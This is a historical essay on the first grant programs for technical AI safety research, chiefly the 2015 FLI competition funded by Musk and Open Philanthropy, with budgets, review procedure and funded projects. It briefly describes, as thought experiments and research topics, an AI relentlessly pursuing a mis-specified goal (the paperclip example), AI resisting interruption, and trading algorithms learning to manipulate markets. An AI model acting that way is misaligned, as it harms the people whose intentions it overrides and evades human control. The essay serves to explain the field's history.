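# The First Grant Programs for Technical AI Safety Research, 2015–2017

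## AI safety research and its funding before 2015

Technical AI safety research is work in computer science and mathematics on making AI systems do what people intend. It produces theorems, algorithms and experiments. Funders often pay for it alongside research on AI policy, law and ethics, which produces advice for governments and courts. Until 2015 hardly anyone offered grants for technical AI safety research. In January of that year Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, and FLI invited researchers from any country to apply for a share. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, added money to that first round and had made much larger grants of its own by the end of 2017.

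### The problem the research addresses

The stock example is a deliberately crude thought experiment about a paperclip factory. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined an AI that manages production there and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The owners presumably want only as many as they can sell, but the goal they wrote down has no upper limit, so a capable enough system would go on turning material into paperclips, starting with the Earth. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview of the subject, retells the example and clarifies the concern. The worry is that a very intelligent system would understand its owners but still pursue, very effectively, the exact goal they gave it, when that goal was a poor statement of what they wanted.

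Perhaps nobody needs to write the goal down, if the system can learn it from rewards? Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, doubted that this helps. In reinforcement learning a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward signal, and somebody still has to define the condition that triggers the signal. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he thought that the paperclip argument applies to both approaches. (GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy.)

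Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford, were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. They picked out problems that machine learning researchers could start on. They wanted algorithms that learn values instead of having them coded by hand. They also wanted systems that can tell a reliable prediction from one that could be dramatically wrong, that keep working when the context changes, and that make decisions people can understand. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) uses older engineering terms for some of these goals. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that a system that meets them does not still misbehave, as the paperclip factory would.

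### MIRI, FHI and their budgets

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that does mathematical work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human interests. FHI was Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

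MIRI depended on donations. According to its *2014 review* (2015), it raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, and the largest sources were fundraising drives and wealthy individuals, many of them from the technology industry. The Thiel Foundation gave about $250,000 in gifts and matching funds, a fifth of the total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and two other donors together provided $200,000 in matching funds, and Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000 in the cryptocurrency Ripple. MIRI spent less than it raised. The tax filing in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows expenses of $947,787, and revenue of $1,127,845 after a loss on assets that MIRI sold.

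This money supported very few people. MIRI started 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. It released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, most of them closer in style to formal logic than to machine learning. It put much of its remaining effort into recruiting, through a study guide, a new overview of its research agenda, and a network of local workshops. The programme still grew more slowly than its director had hoped, which he blamed on a shortage of staff to launch recruitment efforts.

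FHI, by contrast, was founded in 2005 with money from the Oxford Martin School, which stopped funding it directly in 2012, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put the annual budget at about £700,000, enough for 12 staff, nine of them researchers. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers of his possible bias, but the figures came from the manager who ran the institute day to day. More than 80% of the money came through two large projects for industry and academic funders, which limited what most staff could work on, although Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important.

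FHI also studied many subjects besides AI, including population ethics, systemic risk and brain emulation. Subtracting MIRI's expenses from the $1.75 million leaves about $800,000 for FHI, and AI Impacts describes FHI's share as mostly "macrostrategy" (big-picture questions about humanity's future) with limited technical work. MIRI also spent some of its money on outreach and strategy research. Spending on strictly technical research was therefore probably closer to $1 million than to $1.75 million.

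More money would probably have bought more research at FHI in Oxford. A year of one researcher's time cost FHI about £55,000 with bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and support staff. Beckstead heard that FHI had recently advertised a post and found four people it wanted, but could afford only one. But his source also expected that if FHI suddenly received £2 million, it would be limited more by talent than by money, at least until it had searched more systematically. MIRI was already short of people, as its review shows.

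A third group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, barely existed yet. It had £60,000 in seed money from Tallinn and some smaller sums, and had just missed a large grant from the European Research Council.

All these totals depend on a narrow definition. AI Impacts counted organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out mainstream computer science research on verification and control because the relevance of that work is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. A broader count would show a larger field in 2014, but nobody seems to have made one.

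### Why agencies and companies paid for little of it

Public money, mainly from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded much of American academic AI. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, said he did not think his colleagues looked down on safety as a subject. As an example of work that AI researchers considered legitimate, he cited research at the University of Washington on how hard it would be to build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require a system to decide whether an action would indirectly injure someone. He said funding agencies tended to care more about improving basic capabilities. He expected grants to draw academics into safety research but warned that the proposals might be difficult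 to evaluate.

Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle to such funding was the lack of a technical framework, and that until one existed, money from the NSF or DARPA was "conceivable but unlikely". He proposed bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, giving them a few years to publish a framework and some first results, and only then asking the agencies to fund a full programme. Because the agencies would wait for results, someone else would have to fund the early work. That need is a large part of the case for private money in these years, even if the agencies' caution was reasonable.

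Russell thought that many researchers associated AI safety with science fiction or took talk of risk as an attack on their field, and that most were busy with problems that would yield results sooner. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, had convened a panel on long-term AI futures some years before. As Russell remembered it, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. Dietterich, who sat on the panel, found the meeting interesting but thought it produced few concrete results.

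Some military research was an exception. The US Air Force had started a programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, which Russell expected to stay focused on the next generation of aircraft and weapons. Military funders had also paid for some research on machines that consult a human operator when a decision is hard. Both count as safety research in an ordinary sense, but neither had much to do with systems more capable than people.

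Companies had a stronger financial incentive to improve AI than to study its safety. Russell observed that a marginal improvement in an AI algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to whoever found it, while a proof that some future system would behave well had no comparable market. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research personally provided the initial funding for a 100-year study of AI's social effects at Stanford, which was the closest thing to an industry initiative. Two of the 18 research areas in the study's white paper amounted to the problem of controlling a superintelligent system. As of MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the study had not announced when anyone would use its funding to work on those two areas.

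### How a research grant works

FLI modelled its 2015 competition on the practice of the big American science agencies, so its rules illustrate terms that come up with every later grant.

FLI published its call for grant applications, or request for proposals (RFP), on 22 January 2015. It offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams working up to three years, and center grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for new institutes on AI policy. FLI expected about half of the money to go to computer science, and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It sought proposals that conventional funders, such as the NSF, DARPA and corporate laboratories, would generally pass over. It would not fund existing work that researchers had merely relabelled to fit the theme.

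Each application had a principal investigator, the researcher who led the project and was responsible for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), anyone could fill this role, with or without academic credentials. The money went to the investigator's institution, which paid it out. At a university, the department head had to co-sign the full proposal.

FLI then put proposals through peer review in two steps. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words with a draft budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, which went to outside experts whose names FLI kept confidential. A second panel would then rank the proposals and could cut their budgets. The criterion was expected positive impact per dollar, and the call for proposals allowed projects that would probably fail, provided their success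 would matter enough.

Overhead is the share of a grant that the host university keeps for general costs such as buildings and administration. FLI capped it at 15%, so an award of $200,000 left at least $170,000 for research. Open Philanthropy later reported that some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate overhead with their universities. At least some universities allowed such negotiation. Oxford charged FHI £8,000 per researcher per year for infrastructure and required a much fuller costing for posts funded by research councils. Beckstead learned that FHI could usually get the fuller costing waived for posts funded by philanthropists, so a donation could pay for more research time there than the same amount of government money.

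The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the grantees through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that held the money and made the grants on FLI's recommendation. FLI ran the reviews, and the foundation dealt with the universities' grants offices. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) allows two months, from 1 July to 1 September 2015, for checks on the recipients before the first payments.

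Researchers with three-year grants had to report every year on their research and spending, and a committee would decide whether to stop, cut, continue or increase each grant. FLI warned applicants that this report was "not pro-forma" and that the committee would probably end some grants early.

### Musk's pledge

FLI was founded in 2014 and run entirely by volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, Tallinn was among its founders, and Russell sat on its scientific advisory board. It held its first conference, on the future of AI, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Musk took part, according to CSER (2015). FLI also published an open letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. FLI announced Musk's gift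 on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them and was committing the money that day. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI's own account from later that year, also credits the breadth of agreement behind the letter. But Musk had already spoken publicly about AI risk in 2014 and was an adviser to CSER, so the letter can't fully explain the gift. It more likely determined the timing of his donation than his views on AI risk.

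The pledge was for $10 million. About $6 million would go to the first wave of grants, and FLI planned to spend the other $4 million later on whichever areas looked most promising. According to Open Philanthropy, Musk's terms spread the $6 million over three years at $2 million a year, which made it hard to fund shorter projects without leaving money unspent. Open Philanthropy also thought it somewhat risky for an all-volunteer organisation to make the grants, although relying on volunteers kept expenses low. Each year's $2 million was more than MIRI and FHI together had spent on AI safety in 2014, and FLI's volunteers had given themselves a little over five months to choose the recipients. Later in 2015, Musk also helped found OpenAI, an AI laboratory that received a safety grant in 2017.

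## How the 2015 competition chose 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took 160 days to go from its call for proposals to a list of winners. It published the call on 22 January 2015 and asked for short proposals by 1 March. Around 21 March it invited some applicants to write full proposals, which were due on 17 May. A review panel met in late June, FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July, and the grants started on 1 September. One-year projects were due to finish at the end of August 2016 and longer ones by the end of August 2018.

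Researchers had only 38 days before the first deadline to hear about an unfamiliar kind of grant and apply for it. Some probably heard late, because FLI relied partly on people forwarding an email. In *Request for proposals*, Hibbard (2015) forwarded it to an online discussion group on 6 February, just over three weeks before the deadline. The full email appears in *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The email's examples of suitable work are making machine learning systems easier to interpret, making high-confidence claims about how a system will behave, and ensuring that autonomous systems "fail gracefully".

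### What FLI would fund

FLI set two tests, which it called "topical" and "impactful". A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would help even if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Applicants could study advanced future systems directly or work on a present-day problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term one.

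That second option opened the competition to ordinary computer scientists. Someone who studied why image classifiers fail could apply without holding any view about superintelligence. The list of example topics was broad, and a project could qualify even if its topic wasn't on it. Besides verification and validity, the list included security (stopping unauthorised people from manipulating a system) and control (keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running). Lawyers could study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and ethicists could study how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive damage to property. FLI would also pay for labour market forecasts, summer schools for graduate students, and short courses for journalists and policymakers.

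An impactful project offered a large expected benefit per dollar. The Future of Life Institute named eight factors for reviewers to consider:

1. intellectual merit, rigour and originality
2. the probability of success multiplied by the importance of success
3. the chance of opening up new lines of research
4. feasibility in the time available
5. the qualifications of the principal investigator and the team
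6. the part the grant might play in someone's career
7. cost-effectiveness, measured as scientific return per dollar and not per proposal
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public

FLI attached no weights to these, so reviewers had a lot of discretion. The second factor is an expected value, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth 100 rates the same as one certain to produce something worth 10. Reviewers had to guess both numbers, in a field with almost no track record. The fifth and sixth factors can also conflict, since a well-known professor has better qualifications but a grant can do more for a postdoc's career. FLI tried to help newcomers by telling applicants that they didn't need earlier publications on the subject.

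FLI discouraged holders of project grants from passing money on to other institutions, but holders of center grants could do so, since funding research was part of a center's job. FLI wanted center applicants to map the possible AI policies, choose criteria for judging them (such as whether anyone could verify compliance, or whether a policy would stifle useful technology), and then work out which policies did best. It expected most of the effort to go into this last step, which would require detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy.

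The Future of Life Institute's Q&A page, *An International Request for Proposals*, illustrates the rule against relabelled work with a hypothetical researcher who wants to "repackage" a fairly mainstream AI programme. If FLI funded such a project by mistake, it would not renew the grant. Reviewers could partly enforce the rule because each full proposal had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's current research and list all of the senior staff's current and pending funding.

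But the rule was hard to apply, because near-term work could pass the topical test. A computer scientist who already studied software verification could honestly say that verification was on FLI's list. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* that it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It named no projects, so it is unclear how many of the 37 it had in mind.

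An investigator could submit several short proposals, but FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each person or closely associated group. One applicant, Kaj Sotala, wrote on LessWrong while deciding what to submit. He had three ideas: teaching AI systems to form concepts as people do, working out what human values are, and finding a way for an AI to keep its goals when its understanding of the world changes. He considered submitting all three and letting FLI pick. Another forum member guessed that the question about human values would get little money, since FLI seemed to prefer projects closer to code. Sotala also doubted that he could do rigorous technical work, but noted that the first stage committed him to nothing. A longer first application might well have put him off. He submitted the concept-learning proposal, reached the second round and won $20,000, the smallest award of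 the competition.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response "overwhelming". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, and it invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total requested as $105 million, or about $350,000 per application.

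About 75 of the 300 applicants (25%) reached the second stage, and 37 of those (about 49%) won grants, for an overall success rate of about 12%. FLI awarded a smaller share of the money requested, about $7 million of $105 million, or 7%.

The two rates differ because the average award, about $190,000, was little more than half the average request. Winners may have asked for less than other applicants from the start. FLI also pressed finalists to reduce their budgets, and the panel could cut those budgets further. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

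FLI's totals vary a little. It announced about $7 million in July 2015 and reported $7.1 million in its annual report, but the 37 amounts listed in that report add up to $6.7 million. FLI's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The higher figures are close to $7,186,000, the sum of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant, so they may describe the money available rather than the sums recommended. On any of these figures, FLI awarded between 6% and 7% of the money requested.

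FLI counted 16 grant reviewers. If all of them worked on the first round and each proposal had a single reader, each reviewer would have had about 19 short summaries to read in under three weeks. The second round was heavier, with about 75 proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for centers) to assess in roughly six weeks. Tegmark (2015) called the whole review "grueling" in *And the winners are…*. FLI's spending breakdown for 2015 implies that peer review cost at most 2% of its $2.9 million budget, or less than $60,000.

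### The limit of $2 million a year

Musk's yearly limit made budgeting awkward because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally wanted about the same amount each year.

Suppose FLI funds only three-year projects, committing $2 million a year and spending the full $6 million. If it instead gives $300,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project, $1.7 million is left that year for three-year projects, which then also cost $1.7 million in each of the next two years.

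| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year project | $0.3M | $0 | $0 | $0.3M |
| Three-year projects | $1.7M | $1.7M | $1.7M | $5.1M |
| Unspent | $0 | $0.3M | $0.3M | $0.6M |

If every project starts at the same time and spends evenly, a one-year project leaves twice its cost unspent, and a two-year project leaves half its cost unspent. A one-year project costing $300,000, for example, leaves $600,000 unspent. FLI could have saved the leftover money for projects that started later, but this competition had a single start date. As Open Philanthropy put it, using the whole budget would be "essentially impossible" if FLI funded any project shorter than three years.

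Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 eased the problem because it could pay for the short projects. In the example, if Open Philanthropy covers the $300,000 project, all of Musk's money can go to three-year projects. Total spending rises from $5.4 million to $6.3 million, so $300,000 of new money pays for $900,000 of additional research. The real gain depended on how many short projects the panel wanted, and was probably smaller. FLI's accounts show that it spent more at the start than Musk's terms alone would have allowed. In 2015 it spent nearly $2.6 million on research grants, mostly as first instalments, compared with Musk's $2 million a year. These grants made up about 89% of its $2.9 million in spending that year.

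The other remedy was to spread projects over more years. For example, a one-year project costing $300,000 could take $100,000 a year for three years instead, which would leave no money unused. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, helped redesign budgets in this way, and many of the applicants who received the suggestion accepted it. He thought about ten projects would have lost some value without this work.

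FLI had to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. Many of the three-year projects also averaged only around $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that this was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

### Open Philanthropy's part in the review

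Open Philanthropy, which did not yet have its own website, explained its grant on GiveWell's site in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It had followed the competition from the start, partly because it hoped that FLI would give a potential funder more say. Lempel and Dario Amodei, Open Philanthropy's scientific adviser, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff then attended the panel meeting in late June and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its grant. They settled on $1,186,000 because that would fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August, so FLI had announced the winners before the grant that some of them depended on was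 final.

Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when it decided to contribute. Its contribution of $1,186,000 is consistent with that estimate, since it would cover about eight grants at $149,000, the average for the 32 ordinary project grants.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded those eight projects otherwise. By 2017 it was less sure, since the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. The later view seems more realistic, because the panel had the power to cut budgets, but other projects would then have received less. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some winners could have found money outside the competition, although FLI had said that it wanted to support research that would otherwise go unfunded.

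Amodei also affected the outcome as a member of the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals to advance, and 10 of them did. Open Philanthropy's impression, which it called uncertain, is that none of the 10 would have advanced without his support. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected by the panel or withdrawn.

Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence on the panel was probably beneficial. The results weakly support this. Four of the 10 proposals won grants, slightly below the rate of about one half for all finalists, though the other first-round reviewers would apparently have rejected all 10. If the first round had sorted proposals well, these borderline cases should have done much worse than average in the second. However, Amodei was on the panel and may have argued for them again.

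It is unclear whether any of Amodei's four projects were also among the eight below the bar. If Open Philanthropy's own impressions are right, its money and advice account for between eight and 12 of the 37 grants, depending on the overlap, which is a lot of influence for a funder that supplied about a sixth of the money.

Working with FLI was sometimes difficult because its incentives conflicted. As Open Philanthropy's partner in choosing good research, FLI had a reason to point out weak proposals, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, which gave it a reason to make the proposals look strong. Before the second round, FLI passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, based on a poll of its reviewers. FLI had also shared all of the proposals and the panel's written reports, and when Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer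 very strong ones than the estimate implied.

Open Philanthropy's overall opinion remained high. It gave FLI another $100,000 for general support in March 2016 (*Future of Life Institute*), and its account of that grant says that the call had drawn an "unexpectedly high number of strong proposals". The two judgments are compatible, since the field was so new that expectations were low.

### Complaints about the process

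Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was partly unavoidable with such a new topic, and Sotala's exchange on LessWrong shows that the call was broad enough to cause confusion. The 15% cap on overhead also confused some applicants. FLI defended the cap on the grounds that more of each dollar went to research. At a hypothetical university that kept a third of a federal grant, a researcher would need about $319,000 from the government to match $250,000 from FLI. If an institution could not accept the cap, FLI offered to suggest other organisations that could administer the grant.

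The advice about budgets probably did more harm. The original call had offered project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, FLI told the remaining applicants by email that reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. In the email, which GiveWell reproduces, FLI said it expected a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. At the end, FLI urged applicants to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget".

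FLI gave this advice because small grants let it support more people, and cost-effectiveness had been one of its criteria from the beginning. It also suggested that a researcher could use the results from a small grant to apply for a larger one in a follow-up round, which it hoped to offer soon. In line with the advice, twelve of the 37 awards were for less than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range for projects, and only three of the 32 project grants exceeded $250,000.

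Halfway through, though, the terms had changed for applicants, who still had to write a full proposal but might now get only a fifth of the sum they had planned on. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but some proposals from leading institutions that Open Philanthropy considered strong dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never got to ask why, so its suggestion that the budget advice contributed is a plausible guess.

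Open Philanthropy connected these withdrawals with deep learning being somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was already at the cutting edge of AI research in 2015. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks, that of Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. The titles slightly understate the total, since Sotala also planned to use deep learning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*. Withdrawals are only one possible explanation, since few deep learning researchers may have applied. Outsiders cannot check because FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential.

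Open Philanthropy thought that a longer schedule, more planning and more advice from people who had run similar competitions in AI would have prevented some of these problems. It resolved to have researchers from the field comment on the application process and on messages to applicants before they went out in any future competition of its own. It also blamed itself for a mix-up over FLI's press release about the winners, because it had expected more time to review the release but had never said so.

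Some applicants also worried about who was on the review panel, and the outside experts were anonymous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that anonymity was standard practice and described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry. Anonymity lets reviewers be frank about colleagues. But applicants could judge the science agencies FLI was copying by their long records, while FLI was running its first competition.

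The best outside evidence on the panel's work comes from Open Philanthropy, which saw the proposals and attended the final meeting. It considered the panel strong and was pleased with its decisions. It thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. This assessment carries some weight because Open Philanthropy had also read the losing proposals and criticised FLI freely on other points. But it was hardly a disinterested observer, since it was paying for part of the round and its own adviser was on the panel. FLI staff also reviewed its account before publication.

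Open Philanthropy also had many personal ties to the applicants, which it disclosed at length. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. Five were or had been associated with FHI. Nick Beckstead, who helped decide on the grant, had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher who helped FLI run the competition, was Beckstead's friend and former colleague. MIRI's former director now worked at GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. AI safety was such a small field in 2015 that a funder could hardly have found knowledgeable people without such connections.

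FLI had similar ties. Russell was one of its scientific advisers, and according to Siegel, so was Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher. In July they received the two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000. Both were obvious candidates, and a fair panel could easily have chosen them. Rossi, for example, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. But neither the call for proposals nor FLI's answers to applicants included a rule for handling bids from its own advisers, and because the reviewers were unnamed, other applicants could not check the panel's independence.

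## Where the FLI money went and what was published

Computer science projects received 24 of the 37 grants and 57% of the money, a little more than the half FLI had expected. The table sorts the grants by the headings in FLI's call for proposals. The amounts come from *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2015. The expected shares come from the call, where FLI described them as very rough and dependent on the applications it received.

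| Kind of work | Grants | Amount recommended | Share | Share FLI expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | $3,831,833 | 57% | about 50% |
| Policy and forecasting | 4 | $1,768,980 | 26% | about 20% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 5 | $655,210 | 10% | about 15% |
| Education and conferences | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | about 15% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | 100% |

FLI did not label the ordinary project grants by subject, so sorting them takes some judgement. Two $200,000 projects counted here as computer science could also be classed as law, ethics and economics. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University wanted to build moral judgement into AI systems, and David Parkes at Harvard applied economic theory to systems made up of many AIs. Moving both would cut computer science's share to 51% and raise law, ethics and economics to 16%, almost exactly what FLI had expected. Education's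 share was well below what FLI had expected under either classification.

Most of the policy and forecasting money went to Nick Bostrom's strategic research centre, which received $1.5 million, the largest grant of the round and 22% of all the money. The other three grants in that category totalled $268,980. The median grant across the round was $125,000 and the average was about $181,000. The smallest was Kaj Sotala's, at $20,000.

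### Money recommended and money awarded

The recommended amounts total $6.7 million, between the $7 million that FLI announced and the $6.5 million it now reports. The three figures probably describe different stages of the grant process. In July 2015 Tegmark wrote only that the teams had been "recommended for funding", and FLI's page for each project, including the one for *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, still lists an "amount recommended".

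Musk's yearly limit made some of the money hard to spend, which may explain the first gap. The later drop of about $200,000 could come from projects that ended early or cost less than planned, but this is a guess because FLI does not give the amount paid to each project. Open Philanthropy read the first-year reports of the eight projects that had been below the bar and thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

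### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

Bostrom used his grant to found the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge. The grant was worth £1 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. That would pay for about 13 years of one researcher's time at FHI's 2014 cost of £77,000 a year for a researcher with support. The proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact.

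FLI's profile of the project, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar 2016), lists three papers from the first year. Bostrom's own paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, is about how much AI developers should share. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short run, but that in the long run, sharing source code and scientific results could make a race between the leading developers closer and leave them less room to delay for safety. He was more favorable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals. The journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

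Toby Ord's draft compared AI with the development of the atomic bomb, including the secrecy, the competition between states and scientists' role in controlling the result. The third paper, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, was a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. FHI describes Armstrong as a fellow of a separately named initiative, so FLI was probably not the paper's only funder.

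The centre also hired Miles Brundage as its policy research fellow. He built a game-theoretic model of openness and helped organise a workshop on "bad actors and AI" for February 2017, with participants from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. At an earlier four-day workshop with CSER, the Cambridge group, researchers looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda.

The Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, grew out of the centre and published a report on China's AI strategy in March 2018. That year Jade Leung, one of its researchers, told FLI, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". So after about three years the centre had produced a research group but not the policies in its proposal. A lasting group may well have been worth more than early advice about a technology that nobody could forecast,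 though FLI had wanted a centre mainly to compare policies.

Open Philanthropy counted six projects on policy and strategy in the round. It thought at least some of them would probably have happened anyway and doubted that it would have wanted to fund them directly, but it had not studied them in depth and had little confidence in this view.

### Weapons, liability and financial markets

Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons at the University of Denver and later at Oxford, received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. Diplomats at the United Nations had been debating autonomous weapons for three years but usually cited only two or three deployed systems. As Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, explains, Roff used public sources to build a database of 284 systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries. She recorded whether each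 system had any of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, target identification and firing, and combined these into three indices:

- self-mobility, the ability to move without an operator
- self-direction, which concerns identifying targets
- self-determination, which covers setting goals, planning and communicating

Most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction, but few if any had self-determination. Roff thought newer systems would need more of it, because militaries wanted to give them vaguer tasks. She and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", also wrote a paper for delegates to a 2016 UN meeting. It listed conditions for such control, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and time for a person to intervene. Roff had promised a dataset, a framework and advice for diplomats, and produced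 a version of each within about a year.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, received $116,974 to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. A carmaker can accept strict liability, paying for accidents whether or not it was at fault, which gives it a reason to build safer cars. Asaro argued that war has no equivalent, because civilians wrongly targeted by a weapon have no real way to sue, and prosecutors in a war crimes case have to prove intent, which a machine does not have. He wanted commanders to show that they could fully control a system before using it, and he favoured a ban on automating decisions to use lethal force.

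Asaro's proposal promised a book-length study. For the first year, *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (Kumar, 2016) lists only one symposium paper and a series of talks and workshops, two of them at blockchain events. A book was a lot to expect in a year, but his record is thin compared with Roff's.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, received $200,000 to study how trading algorithms could destabilise markets. He was particularly concerned that an algorithm might learn to manipulate prices without anyone programming it to. One known method is spoofing, in which a trader places an order they intend to cancel before anyone can fill it, and profits when other traders react to the false signal. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, Wellman's team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to learn when it works. They hoped to find a pattern that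 regulators could detect, and to design markets that are harder to manipulate. Wellman also wrote a workshop paper with Uday Rajan on the ethics of trading agents.

He continued to work on the subject, and in 2023 he testified to a US Senate committee on the risks that newer AI poses to financial markets, according to the University of Michigan's *Senate testimony* (2023). Of the law and economics projects, his is the most clearly connected to later public policy, though he was already an established professor and the grant was surely only one of the reasons he testified.

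### Forecasting, economics and ethics

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, received $49,310. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project was comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers, to estimate when hardware would be good enough to run something as complex as a brain. It also collected cases of abrupt progress in other technologies, to judge how likely a sudden jump in AI might be. In 2016 Grace, Dafoe and John Salvatier completed a survey of AI researchers' predictions. FHI lists the published version among its selected works on its closing website. It's unclear how much of the survey FLI's money paid for, but the grant looks like good value even without it.

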